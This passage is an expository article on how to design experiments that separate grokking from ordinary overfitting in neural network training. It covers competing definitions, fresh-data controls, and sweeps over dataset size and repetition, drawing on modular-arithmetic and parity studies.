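# Experimental designs for separating grokking from overfitting in neural network training

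## What grokking is and what can be confused with it

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network fits its training examples early, does badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then comes to do well on those too. Until that late improvement, the accuracy curves look like those of a network that has simply overfitted. Telling the two apart and finding out what causes the delay require experiments designed for those purposes.

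### Training, testing and overfitting

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match known answers. The experimenter first divides the available examples into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which is kept out of training and used to measure how well the network handles inputs it has not seen. Many papers on grokking call the test set the "validation" set.

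Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's top answer is correct. Loss is a finer measure of performance. In most of these experiments, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 possible answers has a loss of about 4.7. Training lowers the loss directly and affects accuracy only indirectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a model whose probability for the correct answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its accuracy can still be zero if some wrong answer remains slightly more probable on each example.

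The optimizer is the rule that uses the loss to change the weights, and each change is called an update, or step. Most grokking experiments use Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of each weight's change based on the recent history of that weight's gradients. An update can use a small batch of examples or, in full-batch training, the whole training set. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so in full-batch training each epoch is one update.

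A network overfits when it performs much better on its training examples than on unseen examples from the same source. It memorizes when it fits individual input-output pairs in a way that does not help with unseen inputs. Zhao illustrates memorization with addition modulo 5, which works like a clock with five hours. Suppose the training set holds three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table reproduces all three but gives no useful answer for 2 + 4. The rule of addition also reproduces all three, and it gives the correct answer, 1, for the unseen sum. Because both fit the training set perfectly, the training score cannot show which one a network has learned.

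Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, which favours solutions with small weights. It is a form of regularization, which means steering training towards simpler solutions. In AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, each update shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate (the overall step size) times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, that fraction is 0.1%, so a weight changed only by decay halves in about 700 updates.

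### The discovery in 2022

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They used operation tables, which are grids like a multiplication table where each cell holds the result of combining a row symbol with a column symbol. They tried twelve operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations. The network received each number or permutation as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on a random part of a table and tested it on the remaining cells. The network was a tiny transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings (the vectors that stand for the symbols).

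The paper's first example is a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 updates, but test accuracy barely moved until about update 100,000 and approached perfection only near update 1,000,000. Test loss rose from roughly update 100 to update 100,000, then began to fall. A run stopped at that peak would have looked like ordinary overfitting.

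Training in this setting repeats the same examples far more often than ordinary training does. Division modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible equations, since the divisor can't be zero, and a training set with half of them has 4,656. At the paper's usual batch size of 512, a million updates go through that set about 110,000 times.

For the division run, Power and colleagues used Adam without weight decay and allowed a million updates, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other experiments used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and stopped at 100,000 updates. On permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other interventions they tried.

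The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. Power and colleagues measured this on the same 120 permutations, which give a table of 14,400 products. They ran each setting with seven random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices of a run) and extended the limit to 500,000 updates. When the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the whole table, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. Almost all of the added delay came from slower generalization, since the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 updates and tended to fall with less data.

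With larger training sets, the two curves stayed closer together. The wide gaps appeared near the critical dataset size, which is the size of the smallest training set from which a given model and training procedure can generalize. On one polynomial, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted updates, even when trained on 95% of the table. It might still have generalized with more training, a possibility that no finite run can rule out.

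### A running example: addition modulo 113

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a smaller case in much greater detail. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113 (the sum modulo 113). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on all the others, so the test score has no sampling error. Random guessing gets about 0.9% right.

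They trained a single-layer transformer full-batch with AdamW for 40,000 epochs, with one update per epoch, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low and test loss high. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with five different seeds. Memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five, but the epoch at which test accuracy rose varied from seed to seed.

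The generalization delay is the number of updates between reaching a set training accuracy and reaching the same test accuracy. In this example, the delay is about 8,600 updates, counted from the end of memorization, and generalization takes roughly seven times as long as memorization. The term grokking also covers the division run of Power and colleagues, where the corresponding factor was about a thousand.

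### Definitions in use

Power and colleagues described grokking but did not set a formal test for it. Three years later, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) wrote in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that the definition "is not strict". They say researchers are more willing to apply the word when the gap between good training and good test performance is longer, training performance is near perfect, and the jump at the end is more abrupt, so on this view grokking comes in degrees.

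Nanda and colleagues set a stricter condition. Training loss must improve while test loss gets worse, so that the two diverge, and test loss may drop only later. If both improve together from the start, the run does not count, however late the final improvement comes. They present this as a departure from Power and colleagues, although the famous division run meets the condition, since its test loss rose over some 100,000 updates. Divergence is evidence that the network first adopted a solution that fails on unseen inputs. Without it, late improvement may just be slow learning.

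*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) separates "grokking in loss" from "grokking in accuracy". Grokking in loss requires that test loss not decrease at first, so a flat test loss qualifies, whereas Nanda and colleagues would want a rising one. Grokking in accuracy is a sharp rise in test accuracy long after the matching rise in training accuracy. The paper argues that the two are the same phenomenon because the optimizer works on the loss whichever curve researchers plot. That is true of modular arithmetic as Power and colleagues trained it, but other runs can meet one criterion and not the other.

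It is also misleading to say that the network learns to generalize "after reaching zero loss", because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. A network with 100% training accuracy can still lower its loss by becoming more confident in its predictions, so the optimizer still has loss to reduce throughout the plateau.

Other authors classify whole runs by outcome. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, found four phases of learning as they varied the training settings: comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) still uses these categories. In confusion, the network does poorly even on its training set. In memorization, it does well on the training set but not on held-out data. Comprehension and grokking both end with good scores on both sets, but in grokking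 the good score on held-out data comes much later. A researcher who sorts runs this way must decide how long a delay counts as grokking, and changing that cut-off moves runs between the two categories.

Papers that measure the delay in numbers differ again in where they start and stop the clock:

- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts the epochs from 99% training accuracy to 98% validation accuracy, and treats a delay of zero as no grokking. For a given model size it takes the shortest delay among ten seeds, so that a positive value means every seed showed one. By the letter, a lag of a single epoch is enough.
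- *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) marks the beginning of the rise. Its "grok onset" is the first epoch at which test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum and stays above that for three checkpoints. On one task with two possible answers, where guessing already gives about 50%, the threshold becomes a flat 60%.
- *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) uses four dates, the first moments at which training and validation accuracy exceed 0% and reach 100%. In its example the network memorizes in under 300 updates and generalizes at about 7,000. The 0% mark is fragile, though: on addition modulo 113, random guessing would get about 80 of the roughly 8,900 test pairs right before any learning.
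- Zhao divides the time to reach a given test accuracy by the time to reach the same training accuracy. He warns that moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the result, and recommends reporting continuous quantities such as the loss as well.

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) found only descriptions and examples of grokking in the earlier literature, so they proposed a formal definition in *Grokking Explained*. Let α₀ be the time at which training performance has converged, and let σ_E be the lower edge of a band around the level it converged to. Let σ_S be an upper bound on test performance up to α₀, with σ_S far below σ_E. Grokking has occurred if test performance is inside the band at some later time α₁ and then stays there for much longer than α₁ − α₀. The difference σ_E − σ_S indicates how much grokking there was.

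This definition usefully rules out a brief spike in the test score. It does not require test loss to get worse first, and it sets no minimum delay. Oddly, the longer the delay, the longer the run must continue afterwards to qualify. The division run of Power and colleagues approached its best test accuracy only near the end of its million updates, so the definition, read literally, excludes the standard example of grokking.

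### One invented run, several verdicts

The effect of these choices is easiest to see on a single pair of curves. The numbers below are invented and describe a full-batch run on a task with 113 possible answers.

| Update | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 300 | 50% | 10% | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 900 | 95% | 28% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
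| 1,000 | 99% | 30% | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 45% | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 9,000 | 100% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 12,000 | 100% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 40,000 | 100% | 98.5% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Test loss falls throughout the run. This is not grokking under Nanda and colleagues' condition, and it is not grokking in loss either, because test loss is not flat even at the start. The measure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gives a delay of 11,000 epochs, and the run counts as grokking by that measure if the other seeds behave the same way.

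Zhao's ratio depends on the accuracy threshold. At 95%, it is 9,000 divided by 900, or 10. At 99%, it has no finite value because test accuracy never reaches that level, so the run is classed with runs that never generalized. By the onset measure of *Two Speeds of Learning*, generalization begins before memorization is complete, because test accuracy passes 5% before update 300, when the network has fitted only half of its training set.

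Under Carvalho and colleagues' definition, whether the run counts as grokking depends on two judgements. If training performance has converged by update 1,000, test accuracy up to then is at most 30%, and the first judgement is whether that is far below 98%. After a wait of 11,000 updates, the test score stays in the band for 28,000, and the second judgement is whether two and a half times as long is "much longer".

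Suppose only the last column were different, with test loss climbing from 4.7 to 7 by update 5,000 and then falling to 0.1. The run would now satisfy the strict condition, but every verdict based on accuracy would stay the same. Test loss can climb this way because confident mistakes add a lot to it, so a network that is right on 45% of the test pairs has a high average loss if it is very sure of its wrong answers on the rest. Readers of a paper that prints only accuracy curves therefore can't tell whether it found grokking in the strict sense. The broad sense requires only that test performance rise long after training performance is already high.

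### Questions an experiment has to answer

Even with an agreed definition of grokking, a late rise in test accuracy is not enough to identify its cause. Gning and Dohmatob (2026) note in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and that different mechanisms can delay one relative to another and produce similar curves. The first demonstrations combined small tables, very many repetitions and, in most runs, strong weight decay. An experiment designed to explain the delay has to vary such conditions separately. Eight questions cover the main alternative explanations.

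1. Is it scarce data? Power and colleagues found the widest gaps near the critical dataset size, so one has to ask whether the delay remains when the network has many more distinct examples.
2. Is it repetition? A network that sees 3,830 pairs 40,000 times each has both few examples and many repeats, and an experiment must vary the one while holding the other fixed.
3. Is it an unusual split? Carvalho and colleagues attribute grokking to a mismatch between training and test data, whereas Zhao maintains that a random split of a finite table involves no such mismatch.
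4. Is it the regularizer? Weight decay changes the size of the weights throughout training, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between that size and delayed generalization as unclear.
5. Is it the initial weights? Jeffares and van der Schaar remark that researchers have induced grokking outside algorithmic data by starting from greatly enlarged weights, which leaves open how much of a delay belongs to the task and how much to the starting point.
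6. Is it rounding error? Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, can become numerically unstable.
7. Is it the accuracy threshold? A probability that rises smoothly can produce a sudden jump in accuracy when the correct answer overtakes its rivals, so the experimenter has to check whether the delay and the jump also appear in the loss.
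8. Is it plain abrupt learning, a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop? Such drops can occur with training and test loss falling together, as Nanda and colleagues saw when they supplied new examples at every step, so a sharp drop does not by itself establish that the network ever overfitted.

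## Training in which no example repeats

Training a network without ever repeating an example can test whether a sudden improvement requires overfitting. This fresh-data training either draws new examples at every step (online training) or makes a single pass over a large corpus, as in much language-model training. If the loss still plateaus and then drops, repeated exposure to a small training set cannot have caused the plateau.

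### Why training and test loss coincide

Write *w* for the weights after some number of updates and *L*(*w*) for their average loss over everything the data source can produce. The weights depend on the random starting point and on every batch so far. The next batch depends on none of these, because the program draws it independently. Each example in it therefore has an expected loss of exactly *L*(*w*), and so does the average over the batch:

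E[loss of the new batch, given *w*] = *L*(*w*)

Training programs normally compute a batch's loss before using it to update the weights. When no example repeats, the logged training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new examples, which a held-out test set from the same source also estimates. Only sampling noise can separate the two curves. For accuracy, with 256 new examples and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 256), or about 3 percentage points, and averaging over neighbouring batches reduces it further.

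The argument fails once an example repeats, because the weights then depend on that example and its loss is usually lower than the loss on an unseen one. In fixed-data training, this applies to every example after the first epoch. It would also apply in fresh-data training if the program logged each batch's loss after the update. Settings such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training but not testing, can also separate the training and test curves.

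A network can memorize examples even when its training and test curves coincide. It could store every example in batch 1,000 during the update on that batch, and neither curve would show it, because neither measures the loss on that batch again. To detect this, an experimenter has to save old batches, later test the network on them, and compare the loss with the loss on new batches. A lower loss on the old batches would indicate memorization, and plotting the difference against the age of the batch would show how quickly it fades.

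### How often chance repeats an input

Random draws sometimes produce the same input more than once. If there are *M* equally likely inputs, any two draws match with probability 1/*M*. *N* draws form about *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is about *N*²/(2*M*).

Adding two five-digit numbers gives *M* = 10¹⁰ possible inputs, if leading zeros are allowed. In 100,000 draws, the expected number of repeats is 0.5, and the chance of having none is about 60%. A million draws would produce about 50 repeats, or one for every 20,000 examples, which is far too few to affect a loss curve.

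The running example of modular addition can't be trained on fresh data for long, because addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs. A single batch of 256 would contain two or three repeats, and 100,000 draws would show each input about eight times, leaving only about five unseen pairs to test on. Holding some pairs back for testing would not help, because training would still repeat the remaining pairs. Researchers who use this design therefore choose tasks with many more possible inputs.

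### The same tasks with new and with fixed examples

Nanda and colleagues made the comparison on three such tasks. In five-digit addition, the network receives two random numbers and produces the digits of their sum. In the repeated-subsequence task, it receives a random sequence in which one stretch occurs twice and has to predict the second occurrence. In the skip-trigram task, it receives a sequence of numbers from 0 to 19 and has to output the only one that is 10 or more. Nanda and colleagues trained transformers with one or two layers and otherwise kept the settings of their modular-addition runs, including a weight decay of 1.

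With new examples at every step, training and test loss coincided on all three tasks, and the loss still fell abruptly. On repeated subsequences, the drop came when the network formed induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it. On skip trigrams, the network learned all ten required patterns in one drop. Whole sequences practically never recur in this task, but each of the ten large numbers does, so the network can learn each pattern from many different examples.

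Five-digit addition produced several smaller drops in loss. The researchers plotted the loss for each of the answer's six digits and found that the bumps in the average curve came from the network learning individual digits. One drop in a single digit's loss, around step 270, is invisible in the average because it overlaps with the end of an earlier drop that began around step 150. A loss curve averaged over several subtasks can therefore look smoother than the curve for any one of them.

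The researchers then restricted the training data to 700 fixed examples for addition and 512 for each of the other tasks. Training and test loss now separated clearly, and test loss dropped late, which is grokking in the strict sense. The critical dataset size is evidently not a fixed share of the possible inputs. For addition, 700 examples were enough, although they are only one in 14 million of the possible inputs, whereas on addition modulo 113, training on 20% of the possible inputs did not lead to grokking within 40,000 epochs.

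For the last two tasks, Nanda and colleagues conclude that restricting the data is "necessary and sufficient for grokking". Necessity follows from their definition of grokking, which requires training and test loss to diverge, because the logged losses cannot diverge when every example is new. Sufficiency is too strong a claim, because too little data can prevent generalization altogether, as it did in the modular-addition runs. The paired runs do show that the sharp drop in loss remains when there is no gap between the two losses, and that a gap opens when the same kind of network trains on a few hundred examples. Because restricting the data makes distinct examples scarcer and also repeats them, the runs cannot show which change opens the gap. Separating the two requires varying the size of the training set and the number of repeats independently.

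A similar contrast appears in transformers trained on linear regression. Each training problem consists of some example points from a random linear function and one more point whose value the network must predict. When every update used new problems, networks with a single attention head made almost no progress for a long time under some random seeds and then improved suddenly. Adding a second head removed these plateaus. When researchers reused 8,192 problems, test loss first rose steeply and later dropped almost to the target level. This comparison is less well controlled than the other three, because the network in the second run had an additional component and the researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size until the effect appeared.

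### Inside a plateau: moving sums

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines what a network is doing while its loss on fresh data stays flat. The task it studies in most detail is called the moving-window sum. The network reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16 and must output 16 numbers. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input at the same position and the one before it. For example, an input that begins 3, 9, 12 requires an output that begins 3, 12, 4.

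There are 16¹⁶ possible inputs, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, so no sequence is likely to occur twice. Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 256 new sequences per step, using Adam with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The absence of weight decay also rules out a pull towards small weights as the cause of the plateau's end in these runs.

Loss stayed on a plateau and then fell quickly, and accuracy rose just as quickly. During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, the one easy part of the task. On the rest, it tended to repeat the same number, and the share of outputs equal to the next one rose to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps. The network's internal vectors for the output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Neither pattern was present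 in the untrained network, so the early updates must have produced them.

#### Measuring progress in attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. For each position it computes a score for every earlier position, and the scores determine how much each earlier position contributes. In the moving-window sum, the ideal pattern is known. The first output needs only the first input, and every later output needs exactly two inputs. Gopalani and Hu therefore defined an attention progress measure:

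progress = (sum of |score| over the needed pairs of positions) / (sum of |score| over all pairs)

Absolute values are needed because these scores can be negative. Softmax normally keeps attention scores positive, but the researchers left it out of the attention layer. Earlier work had linked its vanishing gradients to abrupt learning, and they wanted to rule out that cause. With softmax, the plateau was longer but otherwise similar.

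The measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, more gradually than the accuracy did. It rose noticeably between about steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling, so the network was already learning the right attention pattern during the plateau.

#### Changing attention during training

A quantity that rises before the drop may not cause it, so Gopalani and Hu also multiplied the attention scores at the needed positions by a constant from a chosen step onwards. A factor of 10 from the start made the network converge sooner and kept the peak similarity of its internal vectors near 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 had the opposite effect, lengthening the plateau and increasing repetition.

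The speed-up alone is weak evidence because multiplying the right scores by 10 gives the network part of the solution, and almost any such help might shorten training. To test this possibility, the researchers ran a second set of experiments in which they froze different components from a fully trained network and trained everything else from random weights. The plateau practically disappeared with the trained attention pattern, but remained with the trained MLP (the layers that process each position separately) and with the trained embeddings and output layer. This points to attention as the bottleneck, since the other components are also parts of a working solution but did not remove the delay.

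The result is specific to tasks of this kind. Copying or reversing a sequence gave only brief plateaus in the loss, and a task whose answer is the first input repeated 16 times gave no noticeable plateau. Prefix sums, permutations and the addition of numbers with up to four digits gave longer ones. The paper does not explain why attention takes so long to learn on these tasks.

#### Checks in language models

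Gopalani and Hu also looked for the two symptoms of the plateau in Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of open language models with published checkpoints from early in training. They gave each Pythia checkpoint 100 science questions, had it generate eight tokens per question, and compared the internal vectors for those tokens. In models of 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and fell to about 0.43 by step 600.

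These checks support the idea that repetition and near-parallel vectors are common early in transformer training. They do not test whether a language model's loss plateaus and then suddenly drops, or compare training text with held-out text, so they are not evidence of grokking in language models. The paper does not claim that they are. It calls grokking a fixed-dataset phenomenon and adds that online training involves no notion of memorizing the training data. This is true of the logged curves, but only a test on old batches could show that the network had retained nothing from them.

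### Inside a plateau: hidden parities

In the moving-window sum, a partial solution improves accuracy. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which it doesn't. The input is a random string of *n* values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of the values at *k* hidden positions, so it depends on whether the number of −1s among them is even or odd. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that multiplies the values at any wrong set of positions, even two of the three correct ones, is right exactly half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show how close it is to the correct set.

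The experimenters drew new strings at every step and tried 15 network configurations, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and several losses and initializations. For strings of 10, 20 and 30 values and two to four relevant positions, every combination solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials at one or more learning rates. In almost all architectures, error stayed at chance level for a long stretch and then fell rapidly.

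Some of these runs are better examples of fresh data than others. There are only 1,024 strings of 10 values, so one batch of 1,024 draws covers about 63% of them, and a network could in principle memorize them all. Strings of 50 values, which the researchers used for many of their training curves, avoid this problem because even 100,000 batches of 32 would have less than a 1% chance of containing the same string twice.

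#### Search or steady progress

Barak and colleagues reject the explanation that the network searches at random until it finds the right positions, although such a search could also produce a flat curve with a sudden end. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, since its most likely success time is the first attempt, but in a million trials no run finished far ahead of the typical time. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights. Runs that started from the same weights but received different random batches finished at similar times.

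Their alternative is a small but consistent signal in the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the weights. On average, the gradient is slightly stronger for the relevant positions than for the others. In one case they work out mathematically, the difference is of order *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), so distinguishing it from noise takes on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Each weight behaves roughly like a random walk. Its noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the signal's cumulative effect on a relevant weight grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually exceeds the noise. The loss falls only when the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

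The researchers tracked this by plotting the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. That distance increased steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and its growth did not match that of random walks without a consistent push.

They also proved a result for a simplified network whose output is a product of *k* weighted sums, each covering its own part of the string. The network is trained on the exact average loss over all possible inputs, so there is no sample to overfit. With three or more relevant positions, it still spends nearly all of its training time with an error above 49%, and the fraction of time spent at lower error shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. Together, the proof and the online runs show that a long plateau and an abrupt drop can occur without any overfitting.

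Plateaus do not always occur, even on parities. In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the *k*-th power, the error fell from the start, and it fell faster with greater width and larger batches. Networks with the more common ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, had plateaus at every batch size. The shape of the error curve therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

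#### Time and data increase together

Barak and colleagues note that the fresh batches in their design reduce overfitting but tie training time to the amount of data. A network trained for twice as many steps has also seen twice as many examples, so an online training curve alone does not show whether the network needed more updates or more data.

For parities, any two candidate sets of positions disagree on half of all strings, so each labelled example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. Fifteen examples reduce 19,600 candidates to about one, and a single batch of 32 almost certainly identifies the right set. If a network needs many batches, it therefore needs more updates, or more examples for its way of learning to pick up the signal, even though the first batch contained enough information in principle.

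The researchers also trained a network with 100 ReLU neurons on fixed sets of parity examples, in batches of 32. Large sets gave almost no gap between training and test error, and with very small sets the network never found the rule. With intermediate sets, it fitted the training set first and generalized much later. Moderate weight decay widened the range of set sizes that led to a correct solution, while too much made training fail. The network's test error can therefore drop abruptly either together with its training error or long after it overfits, depending on whether examples repeat.

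### Comparing test performance at equal numbers of updates

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) quantified the difference between training on fresh and fixed data for image classification, before the first report of grokking. They trained each network twice with the same optimizer, batch size and schedule. The "Real World" run used 50,000 images 100 times each, and the "Ideal World" run used 5 million images once each. They compared the two runs after equal numbers of updates, up to about 39,000, so any difference in test performance had to come from reusing images.

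This required far more images than the standard CIFAR-10 dataset contains. The researchers generated 6 million similar ones with an image model and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. They then split the test error of the Real World network into two parts:

Real World test error = Ideal World test error + (Real World test error − Ideal World test error)

The second part is the error added by repeating examples, which they call the bootstrap error. They measured it mostly with "soft error", which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The bootstrap error was small for most standard architectures, even when a network did much better on its training images than on new ones. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, the soft errors with and without repetition were often within 3% of each other at the end of training. A second experiment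 with real photographs of dogs and birds gave similar results, although its Ideal World was only approximate, because each of its 155,000 images appeared up to eight times in randomly altered form.

Nakkiran and colleagues claim a close match only until training error in the Real World reaches 1%, because the network with fresh data can keep improving after the other has nearly stopped changing. Grokking happens almost entirely after training error reaches 1%, so the match does not show that repeating data hardly matters for grokking. On addition modulo 113, a comparison with this stopping rule would end thousands of epochs before the late improvement.

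The match also depends on the measure. In one example, a standard image network, test loss in the two worlds diverged drastically while soft error stayed close. The researchers explain that training to convergence on repeated images makes the weights grow and the network more confident, even when it is wrong. The strict definition of grokking is based on loss, so someone applying it to these runs would have seen a large effect of repetition, although the effect on soft error was small.

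Nakkiran and colleagues found larger bootstrap errors with small training sets and without data augmentation (random alterations such as cropping and flipping). They also warn that the error can be large when test performance worsens before it improves. The classic grokking experiments combine all three conditions, so fresh and repeated data cannot be expected to give similar results in them.

Training on fresh data can serve as a control for a grokking experiment. Suppose a network reaches 99% test accuracy after 5,000 updates when every training example is new, and after 50,000 when the training set is fixed. The first number measures how long the task takes when the network cannot benefit from memorizing examples, so only the additional 45,000 updates need to be explained by limited data. In the control, training and test accuracy reach any threshold together, so there is no generalization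 delay, however long the plateau. The control therefore cannot show how a network moves from a memorized solution to a general one, and experiments on that transition need a fixed training set.

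## Varying the amount of data and how often it repeats

For the same length of training, a network with a smaller training set usually sees each example more often. To study the effects of scarcity and repetition, researchers fix the model and optimizer, train on sets of different sizes, and record when training and test accuracy each cross a threshold.

### How a sweep works

If a run makes *T* updates with batches of *B* examples, and the training set holds *N* distinct examples, each example appears on average *R* times:

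*R* = *T* × *B* / *N*

At a fixed batch size and number of updates, changing *N* therefore also changes *R*. Full-batch training is an exception because *B* equals *N*, which makes *R* equal to *T*. So full-batch runs with the same number of updates can vary the number of distinct examples while repeating each one equally often, although each update takes more computation on a larger set.

In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) train each network with ordinary batches for at most 50,000 updates and measure its accuracy every 100 updates. The crossing time is the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches a threshold, such as 98%. The critical dataset size is the smallest tested size at which at least one run reaches the threshold, and the optimal size is the one with the lowest mean crossing time. A longer training budget or a lower threshold can change both sizes.

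#### Updates and epochs

Measuring training time in epochs instead of updates can reverse the result of a sweep over dataset size. With batches of 160, an epoch takes about 6 updates on 1,000 examples and 625 updates on 100,000. Suppose a network needs 10,000 updates to generalize from the smaller set and 20,000 from the larger one. Those times are 1,600 and 32 epochs, so the network appears to generalize fifty times faster from the larger set, even though it needs twice as many updates.

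So and colleagues saw this reversal in their own data. Their networks learned one task in the fewest updates when the training set was of intermediate size, but they needed fewer epochs, or passes over the data, with the larger sets. Measuring how long the optimizer takes to reach a solution therefore requires counting updates.

#### Runs that never cross

A run that ends before reaching the threshold has no crossing time, and leaving such runs out of the average makes a setting look faster than it is. Suppose five seeds would cross at 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 70,000 and 90,000 updates, with a mean of 50,000. With a budget of 50,000 updates, the experimenter records only the first three crossings, and their mean is 30,000. Another setting in which all five seeds cross at 35,000 would appear slower, though it is faster on average.

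The median avoids this problem as long as more than half the runs cross. In the example it is 40,000 with or without the budget, because the two missing runs count as slow no matter when they would have crossed. Power and colleagues reported medians in their sweep of permutation tables. So and colleagues average only the runs that crossed and warn that their means are conditional on crossing. Readers also need to know how many runs such a mean includes.

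A network can also first cross the accuracy threshold by luck. So and colleagues measure accuracy on 80 examples, which means that reaching 98% requires at least 79 correct answers. A network whose true accuracy is 95% has about a 9% chance of achieving that on a random set of 80, and a single checkpoint that does so is enough to record a crossing.

### Modular addition with more and fewer pairs

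In a full-batch sweep on their modular-addition task, Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus and the share of possible pairs in the training set. The table converts their percentages to numbers of pairs. It also gives the training pairs per number, which is how often each number appears on average as the first input.

| Modulus | Share of pairs | Training pairs | Pairs per number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
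| 53 | 30% | 843 | 16 | No generalization |
| 113 | 10–20% | 1,277–2,554 | 11–23 | No generalization in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30–50% | 3,831–6,385 | 34–57 | Grokking, slower with less data |
| 113 | 60% or more | 7,661 or more | 68 or more | Immediate generalization |
| 401 | 5–10% | 8,040–16,080 | 20–40 | No generalization |
| 401 | 20–30% | 32,160–48,240 | 80–120 | Immediate generalization |

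Immediate generalization means that test loss falls together with training loss from the start. Training loss fell at about the same rate for every share of the data, so the differences in delay came almost entirely from when test loss fell.

These runs are full-batch, so at any given epoch the network had trained on each example the same number of times, whether the training set held 30% or 60% of the pairs. The gap between training and test performance still vanished with the larger set. Repeating examples thousands of times therefore does not produce the gap unless the examples are also scarce.

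How scarce the data must be for grokking depends on the task. The number of training pairs doesn't predict the outcome across moduli, since 16,080 pairs were too few for modulus 401 while 3,831 were enough for modulus 113. Nor does the percentage of pairs, since at 30% networks failed on modulus 53, grokked on modulus 113 and generalized immediately on modulus 401. Dividing the number of pairs by the modulus separates the outcomes better but not completely, because 40 pairs per number failed for modulus 401 while 34 led to grokking for modulus 113. Results from a sweep on one table therefore can't be carried over to a larger table by matching any one of these figures.

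Nanda and colleagues could not produce grokking on modulus 401, even after trying six strengths of weight decay with 30% of the pairs. However, they tested no dataset sizes between 16,080 and 32,160 pairs, and some sizes in that range could lead to grokking. On modulus 53, the usual weight decay of 1 did not produce grokking, but a weight decay of 5 did with the same amount of data.

### Why memorizing might cost more with more data

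Nanda and colleagues suggested that a memorizing solution becomes more complex with every added example, while a general rule does not. Varma, Shah and colleagues developed this idea into a theory with testable predictions in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. They assume that a network can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, each of which fits the training set.

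1. Even at perfect training accuracy, more confident answers still lower the loss. A network usually raises its confidence, meaning the score of the correct answer, by enlarging its weights.
2. Weight decay works against this. Varma and colleagues write the total as *L* = (cross-entropy loss) + (α/2) × (size of the weights)², where α sets the strength of the decay. At a minimum of *L*, the two pressures balance.
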